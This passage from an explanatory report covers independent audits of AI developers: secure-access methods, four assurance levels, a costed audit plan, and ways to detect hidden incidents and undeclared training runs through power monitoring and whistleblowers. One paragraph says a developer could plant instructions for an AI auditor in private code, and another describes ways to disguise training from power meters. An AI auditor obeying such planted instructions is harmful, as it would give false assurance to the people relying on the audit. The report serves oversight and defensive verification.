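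| Cryptographic commitment | Showing that a file or model hasn't changed | A fingerprint | Whoever supplied the original file | No | Days | Very low | Usable now |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Test scores and other calculations | The proven statement | Programmers, and whoever wrote the test | No | Months | High per answer | Prototypes on public models |
| Multi-party computation | Totals from several companies; small models | The joint result | Enough participants who won't collude | No | Months | High for models | Usable for simple sums |
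| Query approval | Counts and searches in large datasets | The result, and anything hidden in it | Whoever supplies the data and reads the code | Yes, but slowly | Weeks to months | Moderate | Several trials |
| AI reader | Long records that need judgement | The answer, and hints in its wording | The AI model and whoever wrote its instructions | Follow-up questions within limits | Months | Moderate to high | Early prototypes |
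| One-way link | Routine figures, such as chip-hours | The agreed message | Whoever wrote the program behind the message | No | Months | Moderate | In use in other industries |

### Trusting a person or trusting a question

With low-tech methods, the developer chooses an auditor it trusts, watches her and can punish her if she leaks, but she still learns the secrets. With high-tech methods, she learns much less and so can leak less, but both sides depend more on the hardware, the code and whoever chose the question. For example, if the developer's staff grade every incident as minor, a program that counts incidents graded "serious" will correctly return zero, and the auditor won't learn how many were actually serious.

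The methods that protect secrets best are mostly the worst for open-ended inquiry. Baker and colleagues point out that a human inspector can design new tests from early results, but those results leak some confidential information. An AI auditor could also adapt its tests, but Baker and colleagues don't know when AI agents will be reliable enough.

A partial solution is to let an AI reader answer a limited set of questions about meaning. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes an AI auditor that uses secure hardware and answers yes-or-no questions about private code. A developer could still hide instructions to the AI in the code, but a signed transcript would preserve them, and someone with permission to read the code could find them later.

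It often makes sense to have a person investigate first and use technology afterwards. In a clean room, an auditor might discover that one team downgrades incidents before they reach the log. She and the developer could then write a program that counts downgraded incidents every month and sends her only the total, so the developer doesn't have to show her the sensitive records again each month.

A developer choosing alone will probably choose narrower access than the public would want, because the developer pays for most leaks and outsiders pay for many false findings. As an invented example, suppose a clean room has a 1% chance of causing a $20 million leak and a 2% chance of missing a danger that would cost outsiders $50 million. An automated query has a 0.1% chance of the same leak but a 10% chance of missing the danger. If the developer counts only leaks, it will prefer the query, which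 has an expected loss of $20,000 compared with $200,000 for the clean room. But if both kinds of loss are counted, the expected loss is about $5 million for the query and $1.2 million for the clean room.

Safeguards are most useful in combination. Hurel and colleagues, for example, recommend combining technical, procedural and contractual controls against model theft. Two safeguards that each stop nine leaks in ten would together let through one in a hundred, provided they fail independently. If both rely on the same employee reading the same log, they could let through as many as one in ten. People can also protect the technology. Baker and colleagues note that tampering with a chip's design would normally involve many employees, any of whom might talk.

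### The four assurance levels

How much access an audit needs depends on how sure its readers have to be. The four AI Assurance Levels, proposed in January 2026, connect the two. The methods in the table come from the proposal's lists and the options above.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can reach | Estimated cost | Methods needed | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
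| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one model, with reasoning and numerical scores; a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Contract, restricted login, short interviews | Already possible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals; safety documents, past incidents, computing records; staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Vetting, clean room or company laptop, interviews; an enclave if the tests must stay secret | Early to mid-2026 |
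| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models' internals; any system, process or decision | Several million dollars a year | Embedded auditors, automated monitoring, a full account of computing power | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The whole company, including its hardware, at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Several independent teams, surprise inspections, tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, whistleblower rewards | Possibly late 2027 |

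At the first level, the auditor largely trusts what the company tells her. At the second, she relies mainly on evidence she has gathered herself, but assumes that nobody is actively deceiving her. A third-level audit should catch most concealment. A fourth-level audit is meant to withstand a company that spends heavily on cheating, and could support a treaty between rival states. The proposal for this scale recommends the first level for all developers of leading models and, in the near term, the second level for the most advanced of those developers.

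The designers call their cost estimates very uncertain, and the computing bill for one 2026 investigation suggests that the lowest estimate could be too low for some work. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 of computing to have AI read the agents' records. The agents' message board alone left about 1.2 million file fragments (Hall and Thompson, 2026, *How reliably can AI audit AI?*). The investigators had to ask OpenAI to raise their limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and then to 400 million. An auditor with a first-level budget couldn't pay for that much computing, and if the developer pays, it can also decide how much she reads.

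A review also requires work from the developer. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) lists managers' time, staff interviews and legal checks on documents before release. Some of this work stays the same however small the review is, which makes a review harder for a small company to afford. Homewood and colleagues suggest appointing one person to deal with the auditor and doing an internal review first. The internal review would save time, but it would also give staff a chance to tidy the records before the auditor sees them.

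The scale's designers do not appear to have revised their 2027 dates as of early December 2026, but those dates now look optimistic. They expected second-level audits by mid-2026 if companies invested in protecting secrets and auditors standardised their methods. The first embedded assessments began in 2026, but OpenAI told NPR in November that such assessments still had no standards.

The third level requires that auditors can interview everyone relevant, but OpenAI gives Apollo a list of approved employees. It also requires that someone other than the audited company pay the auditor, but under the White House accord companies hire their own auditors. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's pilots but thinks they are a step back from Sam Altman's promise of employee-level access. Companies could remove these obstacles quickly, without new technology, if they wanted to.

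The technical obstacles will take longer to overcome. The designers give a cryptographic proof of training as their example of the records a third-level auditor would use. In June, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimated that a working prototype was about three years away. Auditors could use weaker substitutes, such as rerunning parts of the training on trusted computers. A few features of a third-level audit may well exist in early 2027, but a complete one seems unlikely by then. A fourth-level audit by the end of 2027 seems even less likely.

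### A plan for four claims

Suppose a developer says that outsiders can reproduce its published test results, that the model it tested is the one customers use, that its incident log is complete, and that it has not hidden any large training runs. The developer has published 12 test results, runs its model on 2,000 servers and owns 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The auditor wants roughly second-level assurance, with some third-level checks for hidden training.

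| Claim | Method | What the auditor sees | What the developer learns | Auditor's staff-days | Residual trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can reproduce the results | Rerun six tests on a company laptop; ask new questions in an enclave | The old tests and their settings; answers to her new questions | Which tests she picked and the new score, but not the new questions | 45 | The chip maker, the enclave's host and the people who checked its code |
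| Customers use the tested model | Compare fingerprints on 60 random servers; send prompts from ordinary accounts | Fingerprints, settings and the server list, but no weights | Which servers she checked | 20 | The server list is complete and nothing changes between visits |
| The incident log is complete | Read the log in a clean room; compare it with other records; interview 40 employees | Reports without users' names; alarms and complaints; what staff tell her | Which records she chose, but not who told her what | 50 | Somebody recorded each incident elsewhere or is willing to mention it |
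| No large run was hidden | Compare chips, job records, electricity use and payments | Totals for each site and job; contracts for chips and rented computing | Which gaps she asks about | 55 | The developer has no chips she doesn't know about |

These staff-day figures are assumptions. Contracts, vetting, planning and the final report would take another 60 staff-days, for a total of 230. A team of six could finish in about eight weeks. At an assumed $3,000 a day, their time would cost $690,000, before computing and insurance. The developer's staff might spend another 130 staff-days answering questions, preparing records and checking code.

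Few organisations could do all of this alone. Homewood and colleagues rate evaluation organisations such as METR high on AI expertise but low on experience of compliance reviews, and give the largest accounting firms the opposite ratings. They suggest combining the two. In this plan, an evaluation organisation could check the first two claims, and an accounting firm could lead the review of the log, the chips and the payments.

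For the test results, the plan allows five days to rerun each test and 15 to set up the enclave. The enclave's computing should take only hours, but legal agreements and code review also take time, and Trask and colleagues consider them the main bottleneck. If the developer had overstated three of its 12 results, a random sample of four would include at least one of them about 75% of the time. A sample of six raises that to 91%, which is worth the ten extra days of reruns.

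Rerunning an old test can't show whether the model memorised it, so the auditor needs new questions of the same difficulty, which the enclave keeps from the developer. Schaeffer and colleagues (2026), cited by Trask and colleagues, found that leaked test questions inflate scores more in larger models. If the model scored 70% on 400 old questions and 66% on 400 new ones, chance could easily explain the difference, because the margin of error is about six points, but a fall to 55% would be too large to attribute to chance.

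For the deployed model, the auditor spends ten days inspecting the software that calculates the fingerprints, five visiting servers and five on settings and ordinary accounts. If 5% of the servers ran a different model, 60 random checks would find at least one of them about 95% of the time. A fingerprint of the weights doesn't cover the standing instructions, the filters or the rules that send some customers to another model. Any of these settings can change how the product behaves, so the developer should commit to them too. Prompts sent from ordinary accounts help because the developer can't easily tell they come from an auditor.

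### Records missing from the log

The last two claims are harder because they concern things the auditor may never see. Under either pathway, secure access protects the information a developer agrees to show but doesn't reveal what the developer withheld, and spending more on security doesn't change this.

Random sampling helps only if the auditor samples from the right list. If she picks entries from the incident log, she can find false entries but not missing ones. Financial auditors therefore also work in the other direction, for example by picking delivery notes and checking that each sale appears in the accounts. The AI auditor could take 100 records of customer complaints, monitoring alarms and emergency shutdowns, and check that every serious incident among them is in the log. At five records a day, this takes 20 days, compared with ten days to read the log itself.

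The overlap between two lists also gives a rough estimate of how many incidents are missing from both. Suppose the log contains 40 incidents, the other records reveal 25, and 20 appear in both. If the two lists are independent samples of all incidents, the total is about

*N* ≈ (40 × 25) / 20 = 50.

The two lists contain 45 different incidents between them, so about five are probably missing from both. This method, which biologists also use to count fish, works well when incidents are left out through carelessness. If someone were committing fraud, they would try to keep the incident out of both lists, and the estimate would be too low.

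The remaining 20 days go to interviews, at half a day each. Homewood and colleagues write that employees may hold back because they fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, worry about breaching their confidentiality agreements, or own shares that would lose value. They also cite an experiment by Balafoutas and colleagues (2020) suggesting that people may lie as a group when they share the reward. Private interviews and a clear statement of what staff may discuss should help.

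Even honest interviews can miss a secret that few people know. Suppose ten of the company's 500 technical staff know about a hidden incident, and each would mention it in one interview out of ten. If the auditor interviewed 40 people at random, she would have only about an 8% chance of hearing about it. Instead, she should choose the interviewees herself, without leaving the choice to the developer, and pick people whose jobs make them likely to know, such as the engineers on call when the alarms went off.

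### A training run that nobody declared

To look for a hidden training run, the auditor first adds up how much computing the developer's chips could have done and subtracts what the declared work used. If *u* is the unexplained share, *K* the number of chips, *t* the time in seconds and *r* the number of useful operations each chip performs per second, the largest run that could fit in the gap is

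*C* = *u* × *K* × *t* × *r*.

An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second. If training uses 40% of that, *r* is about 4 × 10¹⁴. With 100,000 chips over a year, an unexplained share of just 5% leaves room for

0.05 × 100,000 × 31,536,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁵ operations,

or about 1.7 times what Meta used to train the largest Llama 3.1 model. To rule out a run of 10²⁵ operations, the auditor would have to explain more than 99% of the chips' capacity. That would be difficult at a company where chips sit idle, experiments fail and staff label jobs badly. It would be more honest for her to report the largest run that she couldn't rule out than to say that there was none. The plan allows 30 days for this calculation.

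A developer could also disguise training as other work, such as answering customers' questions. Electricity use may reveal this. When thousands of chips train one model, they calculate at the same time and then exchange results, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. Answering customers' questions produces a less regular pattern.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter that measures a whole data centre's power at least twice a second. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute recordings, or about three a day. Of the eight ways they tried to disguise training, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step succeeded. At its strongest, this hid training in up to 73% of the recordings. Over a full day, though, the meter detected at least 87% of such runs, with a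 false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small experiments, training an equally good model with this disguise also took 93% to 267% more computing.

Those results fill part of a gap. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) noted that no published study had measured how often such meters raise false alarms. But the results come from a simulation rather than a real data centre, and Kimpson and colleagues warn that other work with a similar rhythm would trigger the alarm. The meter would help mainly at sites where the developer says it does no large training, since the auditor would expect to see the pattern at a site with a declared training run.

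*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used real measurements on a much smaller scale. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of the electric current going into a GPU and built a model of permitted work. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, usually within a few seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, monitoring 1,000 GPUs separately would produce about 2,700 false alarms a day, although one alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably.

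A developer can also defeat this method by withholding information. If it secretly trains a model while the auditor is recording "permitted" work, the monitor learns to treat training as normal and may miss it later. The auditor should therefore choose and supervise the work for that first recording. The plan sets aside ten days for site visits but doesn't depend on the meters, which aren't ready for routine use.

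The auditor may also not know that some chips exist. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that even a hidden group of 16 H100s would draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes. Because such a group runs day and night, it would stand out if it had its own electricity meter, but not if it were hidden behind a factory's. Parshall estimates that finding groups hidden this way could take tens of thousands of inspections a year in many scenarios, which only a government could carry out.

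Larger runs can be hidden in fewer places. A run of 10²⁷ operations over two years would need about 20,000 H100s and 32 megawatts if it took place at one site, and Parshall counts roughly 50 American industrial sites that use enough power to disguise it. A private auditor can't search those sites either, but she can check financial records. A run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 7 million chip-hours, or $14 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The plan allows 15 days for checking rental contracts, chip purchases and payments. Baker and colleagues treat financial checks only as a supplement because a company can forge documents, although doing so would require accomplices in the finance department.

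### Paying people to come forward

The auditor has time to interview 40 people, but she can invite everyone to contact her. If the ten employees who knew about the hidden incident each had a safe way to report it and a 10% chance of using it, the chance that at least one would come forward would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If only three employees knew, the chance would be 27%.

Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes one of the few checks that could start soon, because they need no new technology. Employees would confidentially see some of their employer's claims, so that they could recognise a false one. They would also meet the inspectors regularly in person, making it harder for the company to stop a particular employee from talking. To protect trade secrets, reports would go only to the inspectors and cover only agreed subjects. For the invented developer, these could be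 unlogged incidents and undeclared training runs.

It is unclear how well this would work, because that depends on how many people know about a secret project and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, so a large secret project would once have been hard to staff. They expect projects to need fewer people as AI does more of the engineering. People would still have to build the data centres and pay the bills, but fewer of them would understand what the chips were doing.

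A reward could make each person more likely to speak. The SEC, the American financial regulator, pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. A private AI audit has no penalties to share, so the developer would have to deposit the money with a neutral party beforehand. If the auditor decided that a report was true, the neutral party would pay without asking the developer. The reward has to be large, because an engineer with $3 million in company shares and a good salary has little financial reason to risk both for $100,000.
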